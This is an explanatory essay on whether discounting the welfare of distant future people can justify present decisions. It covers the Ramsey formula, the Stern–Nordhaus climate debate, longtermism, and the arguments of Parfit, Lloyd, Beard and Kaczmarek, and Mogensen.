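# Can Giving Less Weight to Distant Future People Justify Decisions Made Now?

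## What does it mean to count distant future people for less?

In economics and moral philosophy, discounting means giving a future benefit or harm less weight in a present decision than the same benefit or harm today. Governments do this routinely when they appraise dams, power stations and climate policy, though they mostly discount money. Some writers also discount welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. In their view, a death in 2326 counts for less in a present decision than a death this year, although it is no less bad for the person who dies. Economists call the yearly rate of this reduction pure time preference and write it as δ (delta). The opposing view, temporal impartiality, sets δ at zero, so that equal welfare counts equally whenever it occurs.

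Suppose a government can fund one of two projects for the same money. One saves 1,000 people this year. The other, a better seal on a store of nuclear waste, saves 10,000 people three hundred years from now. If δ is zero, the seal is ten times better. If δ is 1% a year, each of those later lives counts for about a twentieth of a present one, so saving the 10,000 is worth roughly as much as saving 500 people now, and the government should save the 1,000. If δ is 0.1%, the 10,000 count for about 7,400, and the government should fund the seal. The choice therefore depends on how much less distant people count, and anyone who proposes a rate needs to give a reason for it.

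### Why a later benefit might count for less

An official could prefer to save the 1,000 for several different reasons. She may think it likely that nobody will live near the waste store in three centuries, or that humanity will have died out. She may expect the people of that time to be so much richer that they can cheaply reseal the store themselves. She may have no idea whether the seal will hold for three hundred years or hide a leak that somebody would otherwise have found. Or she may grant that the 10,000 will exist, that they will be no richer than people now and that the seal will save them, but still count them for less because they live later, and only this last reason is a pure time preference.

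In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argues that the different reasons for giving later people less weight should be kept separate. He grants that lateness roughly correlates with facts that matter morally, but holds that "a mere difference in timing is in itself morally neutral". For example, long-range predictions are often less likely to be right, but that doesn't make a correctly predicted harm matter less because it is further off. Predictions also don't become less reliable at a steady n percent a year, and some become more reliable with distance: a steel canister is more likely to have rusted through by the year 3000 than by 2100. Parfit treats future wealth the same way. If later people will be better off, their wealth is a good reason to give their gains less weight, but that reason doesn't apply to any of them who turn out poor.

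Another consideration, for money, is what economists call opportunity cost. A return that arrives next year can be reinvested, so it is worth more than the same return in ten years. Parfit accepts this reasoning for benefits that people reinvest, but not for those they simply experience. If a new airport destroys beautiful countryside, for example, people lose next year's enjoyment of the view, but they could not have reinvested that enjoyment to get more of it later.

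His harder case is a policy that will cause some children to be born with deformities, where k dollars would adequately compensate each child. A government that means to pay must set aside almost the full k dollars for a deformity next year, but much less for one in twenty years, because the money will grow until it is paid. The later deformity costs less to compensate but matters no less. If the government will never pay, say because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, there is no saving. An analyst who had folded that saving into a single yearly rate could easily go on discounting the deformity even though the reason for doing so no longer applied.

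This objection is to using a fixed yearly percentage as shorthand for changes in wealth, survival and predictability. The shorthand may cause little error over ten or twenty years, but over three centuries these factors can change in different ways, and a fixed percentage tracks none of them.

People often confuse not knowing an action's effects with the risk that nobody will be there to benefit. That risk can only lower the expected benefit. Not knowing what the seal will do could push the estimate either way, since the seal might do good or harm. But it can shrink the difference that an official can expect between one choice and another. In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) call the idea that these expected differences fade so fast that near-term effects usually dominate the "washing-out hypothesis". Someone could accept that hypothesis, ignore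 the far future in practice, and still set δ to zero.

### The Ramsey formula

Public bodies usually combine several reasons for discounting the future into one number, the social discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which they mark down future goods or money. The calculation is the reverse of adding interest to a loan. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) gives the example of someone who borrows £100 at 3% and owes £103 a year later. At that rate, £103 a year from now has a present value of £100.

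The standard way of choosing the rate bears the name of Frank Ramsey, who wrote on optimal saving in 1928. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, derives it from the position of a planner who wants to make the following sum over time as large as possible:

V = ∫ Δ(t) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt

N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is their average consumption, and u turns consumption into welfare. Δ(t) is the discount factor for welfare, meaning the weight on a unit of welfare at time t. Now let the planner consider giving up k units of consumption today to gain one unit at time t. The sacrifice costs k · u′(c(0)) in welfare, where u′ stands for the welfare that one extra unit of consumption brings. The gain is Δ(t) · u′(c(t)). The planner breaks even when k equals Δ(t) · u′(c(t)) / u′(c(0)), and this break-even k is the discount factor for consumption. Two things make it fall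 as t grows. The weight Δ falls at the rate δ. And u′ falls by η percent for every one percent that consumption rises, while consumption itself rises by g percent a year. Added together, they give the yearly social discount rate:

r = δ + ηg

δ is the only one of the three inputs that reduces the weight of a benefit just because it comes later. The growth rate, g, is an empirical forecast. η (eta) measures how quickly the good done by an extra pound falls as people get richer. If η is constant at 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich, and if η is constant at 2, it does a quarter as much.

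The formula is limited because it takes the size of the population as given and treats everyone alive in any one year as equally rich. Greaves calls the second simplification "by any standards far from innocuous". It means the formula can give a flood that ruins a poor farmer the same weight as one that destroys a rich family's second home.

Climate economics made the formula famous. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change called for early and deep cuts in emissions, while the economist William Nordhaus, who used a higher discount rate, favoured much milder ones. The table gives their inputs as Greaves reports them, along with those of Martin Weitzman, another critic of Stern. The last two columns apply the rates r and δ over a hundred years, using continuous discounting, in which the weight after t years is exp(−rt) for money and exp(−δt) for welfare.

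| | δ | η | g | r | Weight on a monetary loss in 100 years | Weight on welfare in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern (2007) | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 25% | 90% |
| Nordhaus (2008) | 1% | 2 | 2% | 5% | 0.7% | 37% |
| Weitzman (2007) | 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.2% | 14% |

At Stern's discount rate, preventing £1 million of climate damage a century from now justifies spending about £247,000 today, but at Nordhaus's rate it justifies spending less than £7,000. *Debating Climate Economics* quotes Nordhaus's objection that the Stern Review's "radical revision arises because of an extreme assumption about discounting". Greaves agrees at least that the discount rate explains almost all of the disagreement over how much mitigation is worth its cost.

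Most of the gap between Nordhaus's rate and Stern's comes from assumptions about how rich later people will be (g) and how much the rich gain from a little more (η), rather than from disagreement about whether future people matter. Nordhaus's rate is 3.6 points higher, and δ accounts for only 0.9 of them. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ, a pound lost in a hundred years would still count for less than 2% of a pound lost today. The French Lebègue report of 2005 set δ at zero and still arrived at a rate of 4% for periods under thirty years. Stern's own δ of 0.1% reflects the chance that humanity dies out and doesn't count people for less because they live later.

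Other economists take r from markets instead. If money can earn 5% elsewhere, they argue, a climate project that returns 3% is a poor use of it. Greaves replies that funding the project may still be better than consuming the money now, even if investing it in something that pays more would be better still. A high market return is therefore relevant to choosing between investments, but it does not show that the people who would receive the 3% count for less. A democratic argument for using market rates is that they reflect how much present consumption people will actually give up for later consumption, and an elected government should follow its public. But only living people's choices set those rates, and a private investor considers only the return that comes back to the investor.

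### What a small rate does over centuries

From here on the subject is δ alone. At a constant rate, the weight on welfare falls like this:

| Pure time preference (δ) | After 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 0.37 | 0.0067 | 0.000045 |
| 0.1% a year | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.37 |

A rate of 1% is low compared with most interest rates and has a fairly modest effect within one lifetime, but it makes one death today count as much as about 22,000 deaths a thousand years from now. Dividing the rate by ten makes any given reduction in weight take ten times as long, so the weight halves every 69 years at a δ of 1% and every 693 years at 0.1%.

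Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, imagine someone who can spare either one person from torture a decade from now or two people from torture a century from now, with no further effects. They think it clear that the right choice is to spare the two. A constant δ gives that verdict only if it is below about 0.77% a year, the rate at which weights halve over the ninety years between the two dates. At 1%, the two later victims together count for about four fifths as much as the earlier one. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley do accept discounting money, because people expect to be richer later and an extra pound does less for the rich. But an hour of agony is as bad for someone in a rich century as in a poor one.

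### Better outcomes and binding duties

A person who sets δ above zero may be making a claim about value, that the world goes better, other things equal, if a given amount of welfare comes earlier. Or they may be making a claim about duty, that people now are permitted, or even required, to favour those nearer in time, although later welfare is worth just as much. The claim about duty can be true even if the claim about value is false.

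A father who pulls his daughter from a fire before he goes back for two strangers need not believe that the world is better if she survives than if they do. He has what philosophers call an agent-relative reason, one that holds for him because of his relation to her. A firefighter with no tie to any of the three does not share it. We can sort claims about time the same way, by asking whether an onlooker outside history, with no connection to any generation, would also have to prefer the earlier benefit. Anyone who makes the claim about value has to say that the onlooker would.

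Greaves describes a general division between the theory of the good, which ranks outcomes, and the theory of the right, which concerns what an agent ought to do. Maximising consequentialists base the second on the first, holding that one must always bring about the best outcome one can. Many moral philosophers reject this requirement in some cases. Some allow a parent to buy a child an expensive present when a charity would do more good with the money. Others forbid giving the charity money that one has promised to a friend, however much good it would do.

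The formula for V does not settle which of these claims δ expresses. Kenneth Arrow and others have defended a positive δ by arguing that morality lets people favour those close to them. Their critics reply that this confuses how good an outcome is with what people must do about it. A defender can answer that V is meant to rank the courses of action that are advisable within the bounds of morality, not to measure goodness. The critics think it cleaner to keep an impartial measure of value and add the permissions separately. One practical reason to side with them is that a permission to favour those close to us does not oblige anyone to use it. A government with only this permission would do no wrong in choosing the waste seal over the 1,000 present lives, but a planner who puts the same δ into a measure of value and then maximises it has to call that choice a mistake.

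### Two meanings of "subjective reason"

Arguments about distant people often depend on whether reasons to help them are "subjective", and the word has two largely unrelated uses.

In one use, a reason is subjective if it depends on what an agent has grounds to believe rather than on the facts. An engineer whose tests all indicate that a seal is sound has reason to install it, even if it contains a flaw that no test could have found. A clearer name for this is an evidence-relative reason. Greaves and MacAskill use "subjective ought" in this sense. They tie it to the credences, or degrees of belief, that the decision-maker ought to have, so beliefs based on wishful thinking do not count.

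In the other use, a reason is subjective, or attitude-dependent, if an agent has it only because of what the agent cares about. A stamp collector has a reason to cross town for a rare stamp, but a neighbour who finds stamps dull does not, and no facts about the stamp would give the neighbour one.

Both kinds can weaken with distance, but they do so for different reasons and need different remedies. Better geology will strengthen an official's reason to protect the people of 2326 if it is weak because she cannot tell what would protect them, but not if it is weak because she does not care about them. Public opinion raises the same issue. Parfit reports an argument that a democratic government ought to discount the further future because its voters care less about it, and he separates this from the question of whether a community may discount at all. A survey could show that voters are indifferent,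 but deciding whether their indifference gives anyone a reason takes argument.

### The argument from numbers

Much of the recent interest in δ comes from people who want it to be zero, because much follows if it is. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority now. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) distinguish this weak version from a strong one, on which it is the key priority. They also point out that a claim about how much value is at stake implies an "ought" only if people have a weighty duty to promote value. The argument in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, with that step made explicit, is as follows.

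1. The expected number of future people is vast. Suppose humanity has only a 0.1% chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That alone gives an expected 10^14 people, over 10,000 times the number alive today.
2. Welfare matters equally whenever it occurs.
3. Some present acts foreseeably change the long run, because the world can fall into states that tend to last, as a golf ball rolling about a windy green stays put once it drops into the hole. Extinction is such a state. On one estimate a $20 billion system for deflecting asteroids would halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century.
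4. The expected benefits of such acts dwarf what the same money could do in the near term. With 10^14 people at stake, the asteroid system saves 50 million lives in expectation, at $400 each.
5. When one act has far better effects than the alternatives and costs the agent little more, the agent must do it. A passer-by may decline to wade into a pond for a child's football, but not for a drowning child.

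The first four premises support a conclusion about value, and the fifth turns it into one about duty. Greaves and MacAskill state both conclusions more carefully. Their axiological strong longtermism (axiology is the theory of value) is the claim that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at some surprisingly late date, say a hundred years from now. Deontic strong longtermism adds that one ought to choose such an option.

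In their proof, the best available near-term benefit is 1, and some option brings 10 to the far future without causing near-term harm. The best possible total is therefore at least 10, so any option that achieves at least 90% of it must be worth at least 9. At most 1 of that can come from near-term effects, so at least 8 comes from the far future.

Critics have challenged several of the premises. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen rejects the principle that high stakes override ordinary permissions and constraints, so someone who agrees with him can accept the whole claim about value and still deny the duty. A defender of discounting rejects an earlier premise, the second. Greaves and MacAskill concede that a zero rate of pure time preference is "near-essential" to their argument, and that the argument "would not go through" with even a modest positive rate.

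The numbers mostly support them. Ten billion people a century is 100 million births a year. With a δ of 1%, an endless succession of such years is equivalent to only ten billion present lives. The years after the first century account for fewer than four billion of these, less than half the number of people alive today. With a δ of 0.1%, the endless total is a hundred billion. Both totals are far below 10^14, even though they assume that humanity never dies out. The cost of each future life saved by the asteroid system rises from $400 to about $4 million with a δ of 1% and $400,000 with a δ of 0.1%. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that saving a life with antimalarial bednets costs around $4,000.

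A cheaper way of reducing risk can still do more good than near-term charity at the lower discount rate. Greaves and colleagues suppose that £1 billion in grants could cut the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 0.001%. Without discounting, a £10,000 donation would then be worth 10,000 lives, against about four if it went to the best near-term charities. The donation is worth roughly one future life if δ is 1%, which is less than the charities achieve, and ten if δ is 0.1%, which is more. Adding the eight billion people now alive, who would presumably also suffer in the catastrophe, doesn't change which option is better at either rate.

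## Is distance in time by itself a reason to help someone less?

Most moral philosophers who have written on the question think distance in time is not by itself a reason to help someone less. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, lists more than twenty of them, from Henry Sidgwick in 1907 to Toby Ord in 2020. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, quotes John Broome's remark that to many philosophers discounting welfare "seems a reprehensible practice", but defends a form of it based on kinship. Lloyd defends the stronger view that we have weaker duties to save people who are further off in time, simply because they are further off.

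### The case for impartiality

The philosopher Simon Caney, whom Lloyd quotes, treats discounting as a kind of discrimination. He argues that a government may favour people who need help more, or perhaps deserve it more, but not because of their race, gender or class, which don't affect the strength of anyone's claim. He thinks the same applies to when a person lives. If a dam bursts in 2326 and breaks a woman's legs, the date doesn't affect how much she suffers or what she deserves. Ramsey, whose formula includes δ, nevertheless called the practice "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weak imagination.

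Another argument compares time with space. Gregory Kavka holds that where people live makes no difference to whether they deserve our help, and asks, "Why should location in time be any different?" An official who discounted deaths by 1% for every kilometre between the victim and the capital would count a death 460 kilometres away as a hundredth of a death in the capital. Hardly anyone would accept that rule, and a δ of 1% a year looks very similar.

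Ramsey himself once wrote differently about the future. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, quote a piece printed in 1931 in which he describes a picture of the world drawn in perspective, where "the stars are as small as three-penny bits". He adds that the eventual cooling of the world has almost no present value at compound discount. But Ramsey gave less weight to things distant in space as well as in time, so the passage gives little support to discounting only for time.

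The comparison with space does not prove that distance in time is morally irrelevant. Frances Kamm argues that nearness in space does affect our duties to give aid, and someone who agrees with her could accept the comparison and conclude that nearness in time affects them too. Time also differs from space in at least one obvious way, since causes work forwards in time and never backwards. But the comparison does mean that anyone who discounts for time alone has to find a difference of this sort and show that it matters morally.

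Caney's argument also has a gap. It concerns the properties of the people we might help, but special duties come from relations. The father who pulls his daughter from the fire needn't think she has some merit the two strangers lack. So a defender of discounting can accept everything Caney says about dates and still claim that being near someone in time is a relation that strengthens duties. But not every relation does this, since two people don't owe each other anything because they share a birthday or a skin colour.

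### Discounting among people alive today

Some of the people who lose from a positive δ are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) illustrates this with a δ of 3% and generations 25 years apart. If a mother and her son have equally good lives, his lifetime welfare gets about half the weight of hers, because each year of his life comes 25 years after the matching year of hers. His daughter's welfare gets about a quarter, even though all three may be alive now. At a δ of 1%, the son's welfare gets 78% of the weight of his mother's, and his daughter's gets 61%.

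Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, reaches a related result for consumption. She shows that, under standard assumptions, deciding how to trade off age groups today is equivalent to deciding how fast to discount the consumption of future generations, and that "caring more about the future means caring less about the elderly". On these assumptions, anyone who discounts future generations' consumption has to justify giving less weight to the young than to the old today. A government that lowers its discount rate out of concern for future generations also has to accept giving less weight to the elderly than it did before.

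Someone might hold that people who are alive at the same time must count equally, whatever their ages. If so, a person born in 1950 counts the same as one born in 2020, who will count the same as one born in 2090, and repeating this step gives everybody equal weight. A discounter can avoid this conclusion by ignoring birth dates and discounting only for the time between our choice and the harm. Lloyd defends this version of discounting, under which a death next year counts the same whether the victim is nine or ninety.

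### Lloyd's two missiles

Lloyd's main example, Bunker, concerns a woman who will spend the rest of her life inside a military bunker with two missile launchers. In five days, the smaller missile will fire at Town One and kill all 5,000 residents. In seventy years, the larger missile will fire at Town Two and kill all 6,000 people living there by then. She can deactivate only one missile. The question is which one she should stop, all else being equal.

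Many of the people Lloyd has asked say the woman should save the smaller town, Town One. He calls the view behind this answer Robust Temporalism. On this view, nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save. Lloyd thinks she would act wrongly if she saved the larger number. He can still accept that the world goes better if the 6,000 live, because Robust Temporalism is a claim about duty.

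Lloyd separates his view from several others that use time as a stand-in for something else. For Mogensen, time stands in for kinship, and Lloyd groups the economists Beckerman and Hepburn with Mogensen. For Avner de-Shalit, it stands in for membership of a moral community that thins out over the generations. Lloyd would still give less weight to a distant person who turned out to be close kin or a full member of the community, while these writers would have no reason to.

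Bunker is fairly weak evidence. Lloyd reports informal conversations, and people who imagine the case may find it hard to believe that nobody will find the launcher or evacuate the town in seventy years. The verdict also requires only a small discount. Saving the 5,000 is better if people seventy years from now count for less than five sixths as much as people now, which at a constant rate means a δ above 0.26% a year. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley's verdict on their torture case rules out only rates above 0.77%. Anyone whose rate falls between the two can agree with Lloyd about the missiles and with them about the torture.

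Parfit's intuition about a similar case conflicts with Lloyd's more directly. Some economists defend discounting by arguing that without it the present generation would have to make enormous sacrifices for its successors. In *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, Parfit replies that this is a reason to limit the sacrifice, not to count later people for less. He imagines that we can prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later. Both would require the same sacrifice from us, so he thinks it implausible that the major one is less worth preventing. Bunker has the same structure, with a smaller gap between the two disasters. Since people's reactions to the cases differ, Lloyd needs to explain why nearness in time should matter, and he offers an explanation.

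### Regions of moral concern

An agent's region of moral concern, in Lloyd's terms, is everything in space and time that the laws of nature allow her to affect from where she is now. The past lies outside it, which is why nobody alive today can have a duty to prevent the Second World War. So does any event too far away for a light signal to arrive in time. If she has a duty now to influence some event, that event must lie inside the region. (In physics, this is her future light cone.)

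The woman in the bunker now and the residents of Town One in five days' time have almost the same region. Both can affect most of what happens over the next seventy years, while the residents of Town Two, at the moment their missile strikes, can affect none of it. So the woman and the people of Town One share a moral burden, because in working out their duties both must consider events that the people of Town Two can no longer affect. Lloyd compares this bond to friendship, family and common nationality, which many philosophers think create special obligations. He suggests that the more two agents' regions overlap, the stronger their duties to help each other. He admits that he has no complete theory of which relationships create such duties, and claims only to have shifted the burden of proof onto his critics.

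The proposal lets Lloyd answer Kavka by discounting the duty to save for distance in time but not for distance in space. Suppose a woman in London can save either a man in Paris or a man in Sydney, and both will otherwise die at noon on the same day next year. Each man's region at that moment lies wholly inside the region she has now, since otherwise she could not reach him. Regions that open at the same moment are the same size, so the two men's regions overlap hers equally, and the overlap gives her no reason to prefer the man in Paris. If one of the men would instead die seventy years later, his region would overlap hers less, and her duty to save him would be weaker.

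Space does make a tiny difference to what Lloyd calls "spooky" duties, which concern acts that affect people without physically reaching them. Some philosophers believe that destroying an artist's work after her death makes her earlier life go worse. If such effects are possible, one person now could owe something to another person now. Space then matters because the present regions of two people in different places do not quite coincide. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so a person on Earth has more of her region in common with someone on the Moon now than with her next-door neighbour four seconds from now. Lloyd points out that a temporalist can reject spooky duties or decline to discount them.

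### Is overlap anything more than nearness?

Lloyd says he does not yet know how to define the degree of overlap, because space and time may have no bounds. This is a bigger problem than he allows. As Beard and Kaczmarek note, when one agent lies inside another's region, so does the first agent's entire region. The woman in the bunker can therefore affect everything that the people of Town One or Town Two can affect. If we measure overlap as a share of the victims' regions, it is 100% for both towns.

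We could measure it as a share of her region instead, but then the answer depends on when history ends. The region expands in three dimensions of space as time passes, so its size grows with the fourth power of the time remaining. If a billion years remain, starting seventy years late removes about three ten-millionths of the region, far too little to outweigh a thousand extra lives. If history ends after a century, the late start removes more than 99% of the region, so Town Two hardly counts.

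A third option is to count only the stretch of history that Town One can affect and Town Two cannot, which is just the time between the two missiles. More generally, for anyone the woman could save, the size of the overlap depends only on the date, so working it out adds nothing to knowing how many years away the danger is.

That doesn't refute the proposal, since a new description of nearness could still show why it matters. To test whether sharing a moral burden creates a special duty, Beard and Kaczmarek describe George and Jane, who divorced long ago and no longer owe each other anything as a couple, though both have special duties to their children. Jane and their daughter Judy are in a burning building, and George can save only one of them. George shares duties with Jane that he does not share with Judy, yet he should obviously save Judy.

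Lloyd answers that his view concerns what agents could possibly influence, not the duties they actually share. He told Beard and Kaczmarek that cases like theirs were one reason he chose this approach. The case also leaves open whether shared duties count for a little, since George's tie to his daughter could outweigh them. But if sharing actual duties does so little to bind George to Jane, it is hard to see why sharing merely possible ones should bind strangers. Beard and Kaczmarek support this objection with a second case. People alive now might have owned slaves, and would then have owed reparations, a duty they could not share with later generations. It seems absurd that the possibility of having done this wrong together should strengthen what living people owe one another.

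Lloyd's account also differs from friendship and family in another way. Suppose a girl of fifteen lives in Town Two today and will be eighty-five when the larger missile strikes. She and the woman in the bunker can both affect the next seventy years, which is supposed to bring people together. Yet Lloyd compares the woman's region now with the girl's region at the moment of harm, so the girl's claim is as weak as that of a neighbour who will be born decades from now. Friendship and parenthood are ties to a person rather than to that person at a particular date. A father who could prevent his daughter from going blind at fifty would not think the duty weaker because she will have fewer years left to influence by then.

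### Infants, animals and harm

The argument also covers only moral agents, beings who can have duties. Lloyd accepts that a being without duties has no region of moral concern, so distance in time cannot reduce any overlap with ours. If the two missiles threatened 5,000 and 6,000 cattle, the argument would give no reason to save the smaller herd. Lloyd also accepts that, other things being equal, we would owe more to fellow agents than to non-agents, and he calls a hierarchical theory of moral status the "natural bedfellow" of his view.

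Lloyd thinks the weight on distant people never falls below a floor set by the general duty to save that we owe to everyone, and he finds it reasonably plausible that this floor is below 1/500 of the weight on a person in danger now. A difference this large is a problem because newborn babies have no duties, so on his account nearness gives them no claim beyond the general duty. It would follow that we should save one adult stranger tomorrow over 500 newborn strangers tomorrow. Lloyd does not draw this conclusion. He could avoid it by counting the duties that babies will have when they grow up, or by finding another reason to protect them, but that reason would have to supply nearly all the weight we give to saving them.

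Whether nearness strengthens the duty not to harm people is a separate question. Most people think it takes more lives to justify sacrificing a friend than a stranger, and Lloyd finds that most temporalists think something similar about nearness in time. Some of those he spoke to would even discount future killings more steeply than future failures to save. Someone with that view will be more willing to accept a plan that relieves hunger now by burning more fossil fuel, even if the emissions kill people later. Parfit, by contrast, holds that special relations of any kind make no moral difference when our acts may inflict severe harms.

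### Help that can travel only one way

Beard and Kaczmarek think Lloyd was right to look at what people can affect, but they defend a time preference on different grounds. They argue that people in trouble now can get help only from people alive now, while people in trouble in 2096 can also get help from anyone born in the meantime.

Beard and Kaczmarek illustrate this with a mining accident that has left injured miners in two shafts, A and B. A narrow tunnel lets rescuers pass from A to B but not back. You are in A and can help one person. Everyone's life is equally valuable, but only rescuers in A can help the injured there, while rescuers from both shafts can help the injured in B. If all the rescuers treated every claim as equally strong, the injured in B would receive more care in total. Beard and Kaczmarek conclude that you should favour the injured in A. They think equality requires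 that each person receive the same total concern from everyone, and that this may require each of us to care unequally.

This is a difference between time and space, since rescuers can travel in both directions between Paris and Sydney, and it is a sensible reason for leaving some problems to our successors. But that reason depends on who else will help. If all the uninjured miners in B have already left, the injured there depend on you just as much as those in A do, and the reason to favour A disappears. Beard and Kaczmarek raise a version of this problem, in which a crystal ball reveals that future people will not help, but leave it for later work. They also dismiss choices between two otherwise inevitable catastrophes as too unlikely to matter. That may be fair for policy, but Bunker is such a choice, and if nobody else will ever stop the larger missile, their argument gives the woman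 no reason to let it fire.

They also believe that a pure time preference would only slightly weaken the case for preventing extinction. A constant δ of 1% would weaken it far more, since it raises the cost per life saved by the asteroid system by a factor of 10,000. Their claim is more plausible if the preference is really for helping people whom nobody else can help, because later generations cannot reverse an extinction that happens before they are born.

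### What economists are ranking

Kelleher (2017), in *Pure time preference in intertemporal welfare economics*, argues that philosophers have misread the economists they criticise. To compare policies, an economist lists how well each person fares under each policy and uses a formula to turn each list into a number. Philosophers usually take this number to measure how good the outcome is, but Kelleher replies that economists may instead be ranking policies by how strong the reasons are for choosing them.

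Suppose one policy gives 10 units of welfare to people now and 4 to people later, and another gives 4 now and 12 later. The second has the larger total, 16 rather than 14. If later welfare counts for half, the first has the larger total, 12 rather than 10. On Kelleher's reading, an economist can agree that the second outcome is better and still recommend the first policy. He thinks this undercuts the most common philosophical objection to pure time preference, which he traces back at least to John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*.

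This shows that economists are not making one particular mistake, but they still need a reason for giving later welfare half the weight. A person who will live later can accept that nobody thinks her welfare is worth less and still ask why the planner should act as if it were. Kelleher cautiously concludes that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances, unless a final objection, suggested by a chapter of an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report, is sound.

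In *Pure Time Preference*, Lowry and Peterson (2016) defend only the claim that pure time preference is rationally permissible. Johansson and Rosenqvist object that if two options have equal intrinsic value, we have a reason to be indifferent between them. Lowry and Peterson answer that the equal values cancel out and leave us no reason to be indifferent. Even if they are right, their answer applies only when the options have equal intrinsic value.

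Lloyd discusses a health service that can buy an expensive patented drug now, or wait ten years for the patent to expire and save more lives with the same money. According to James Wilson's rough calculations, which Lloyd quotes, a pure discount rate would typically have to be at least 3% a year to justify buying now. Wilson finds that implausible, because at 3% a benefit in a hundred years is worth less than a twentieth of one today. Lloyd replies that the rate could be 3% for the first ten years and lower after that. Even then, the service would have to tell the patients of the 2030s that it could have saved more of them, but chose to save a smaller number of earlier patients because those patients were ill sooner.

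## Can closer ties to nearer generations justify favouring them?

Most people care more about their grandchildren than about descendants they will never meet, and they would say this is because of family ties, not because of when those people live. Arrow and other economists appeal to this partiality to defend a positive rate of pure time preference (δ). Stern rejects pure time preference, but he called this the "only ethical argument for positive δ" with "some traction". Mogensen, who took the title of his paper *The only ethical argument for positive δ?* from that remark, calls the idea discounting for kinship. The only earlier sustained discussion he could find among philosophers was less than a page by Parfit.

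### From partiality to a discount

The argument starts from ordinary morality, which lets parents favour their own children strongly and may even require it. According to *Parental partiality and the intergenerational transmission of advantage* (2015), this can give the favoured children unfair advantages, but few people conclude that parents should stop. Ordinary morality also lets people favour their grandchildren, though less strongly, and their great-grandchildren less still. The next generation consists of our children or, for the childless, perhaps nephews and nieces, and each generation after that is one step further removed. So Mogensen concludes that we may give each generation's welfare less weight than that of the generation before. He counts as kinship whatever relationships within families give people reasons to favour one another, whether or not they are biological.

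Suppose a woman gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 1 and her child's a weight of 100. The extra 99 comes from kinship. If that extra halves with each generation, her grandchild's welfare has a weight of about 50, her great-grandchild's about 26, and that of a descendant ten generations after her child about 1.1. The weight never falls below 1, because being distantly related to someone is no reason to care about them less than about a stranger.

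### Parfit's two objections

Parfit did not dispute this, but he objected to using it to defend the constant discount rate that economists normally apply to every kind of effect.

A constant rate doesn't fit the woman's weights. If a generation is 25 years, her δ is about 2.7% a year between her child and her grandchild, less than 0.2% ten generations later, and soon practically zero. Mogensen accepts that δ must decline. Economists usually avoid declining rates because a planner who uses one can make a plan that she foreseeably wants to abandon later, even if she learns nothing new. Mogensen replies that such a change of plan may be irrational in one person but not in a society, because its later members are different people with different children to favour, and different people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

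Parfit also objects that special relationships don't count when we inflict grave harms, which Mogensen finds hard to believe. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people onto one, but far fewer would if the one were the driver's own child. In a talk on the subject, Mogensen adds that Dante puts people who murder their relatives in the frozen lake at the bottom of hell.

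These examples show that kinship strengthens our reasons not to harm relatives, but to justify a discount on harms to distant people, it would have to weaken our reasons not to harm everyone else. Most people would think a father had no right to divert a trolley away from his own child and onto a stranger's child. So even if kinship allows a generation to save 1,000 of its own members instead of sealing an old waste store, it may not allow the same generation to build a leaking store to get cheaper electricity.

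Mogensen also appeals to what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so a few centuries later there may be nobody alive who would also have existed under a different policy. On some accounts, the policy can't have harmed these people, because it didn't leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Mogensen infers only that it is difficult, in such cases, to treat harming people as a special category that we may not discount, not that their suffering is unimportant. The argument doesn't apply to a risk that we impose on children who are already alive and may still be living in 2090. It also depends on a disputed account of harm, since a leak that poisons a woman in 2326 seems to harm her even if she owes her existence to the policy that caused the leak.

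### Strangers in every generation

Mogensen sees three further limits to discounting for kinship. The first comes from comparing descendants with strangers. If we weighted people 500 years from now as if δ had been 1.5% throughout, one person alive today would count as much as 1,710 of our descendants. But if we may not count descendants for less than living strangers, we would then have to value one of our own over 1,710 strangers alive now. Mogensen thinks that would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

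Kinship also gives us no reason to discount the welfare of people who will descend from somebody else. Consider a rich country that can either cut its emissions, which mostly protects later inhabitants of poor countries, or pay for development in those countries now. Bjørn Lomborg calculated that the money rich countries would spend complying with the Kyoto Protocol, an early climate treaty, could provide basic health care, education, water and sanitation for everyone in the developing world. Most citizens of rich countries are equally unrelated to the people who would gain from either policy, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the earlier group, and their δ for this choice should be zero.

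Everyone would also have a different set of discount factors, since everyone has different relatives. An economist advising a government wants one δ for future generations as a whole, and discounting for kinship doesn't seem to give one.

### Humanity as a family

Mogensen answers that some decisions belong to everyone alive, acting together. He imagines that Hiroko's son Kasei, Nadezhda's daughter Nikki and a stranger, Zoya, are all drowning. Neither mother can save anyone alone, but together they can save two of the three. Hiroko knows neither Nikki nor Zoya, so she has no reason of her own to prefer Nikki, and Nadezhda likewise has no reason to prefer Kasei to Zoya. Yet together the two women clearly have most reason to save Kasei and Nikki, so as a pair they have a reason of partiality that neither has alone.

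He suggests that the world community has such reasons when it deals with climate change, dangerous biotechnology or risks from artificial intelligence. Everyone born later will descend from somebody now alive, so from the world community's point of view all future people are family, and the next generation is closer family than the one after it. It then makes sense to use a single set of declining weights for whole generations.

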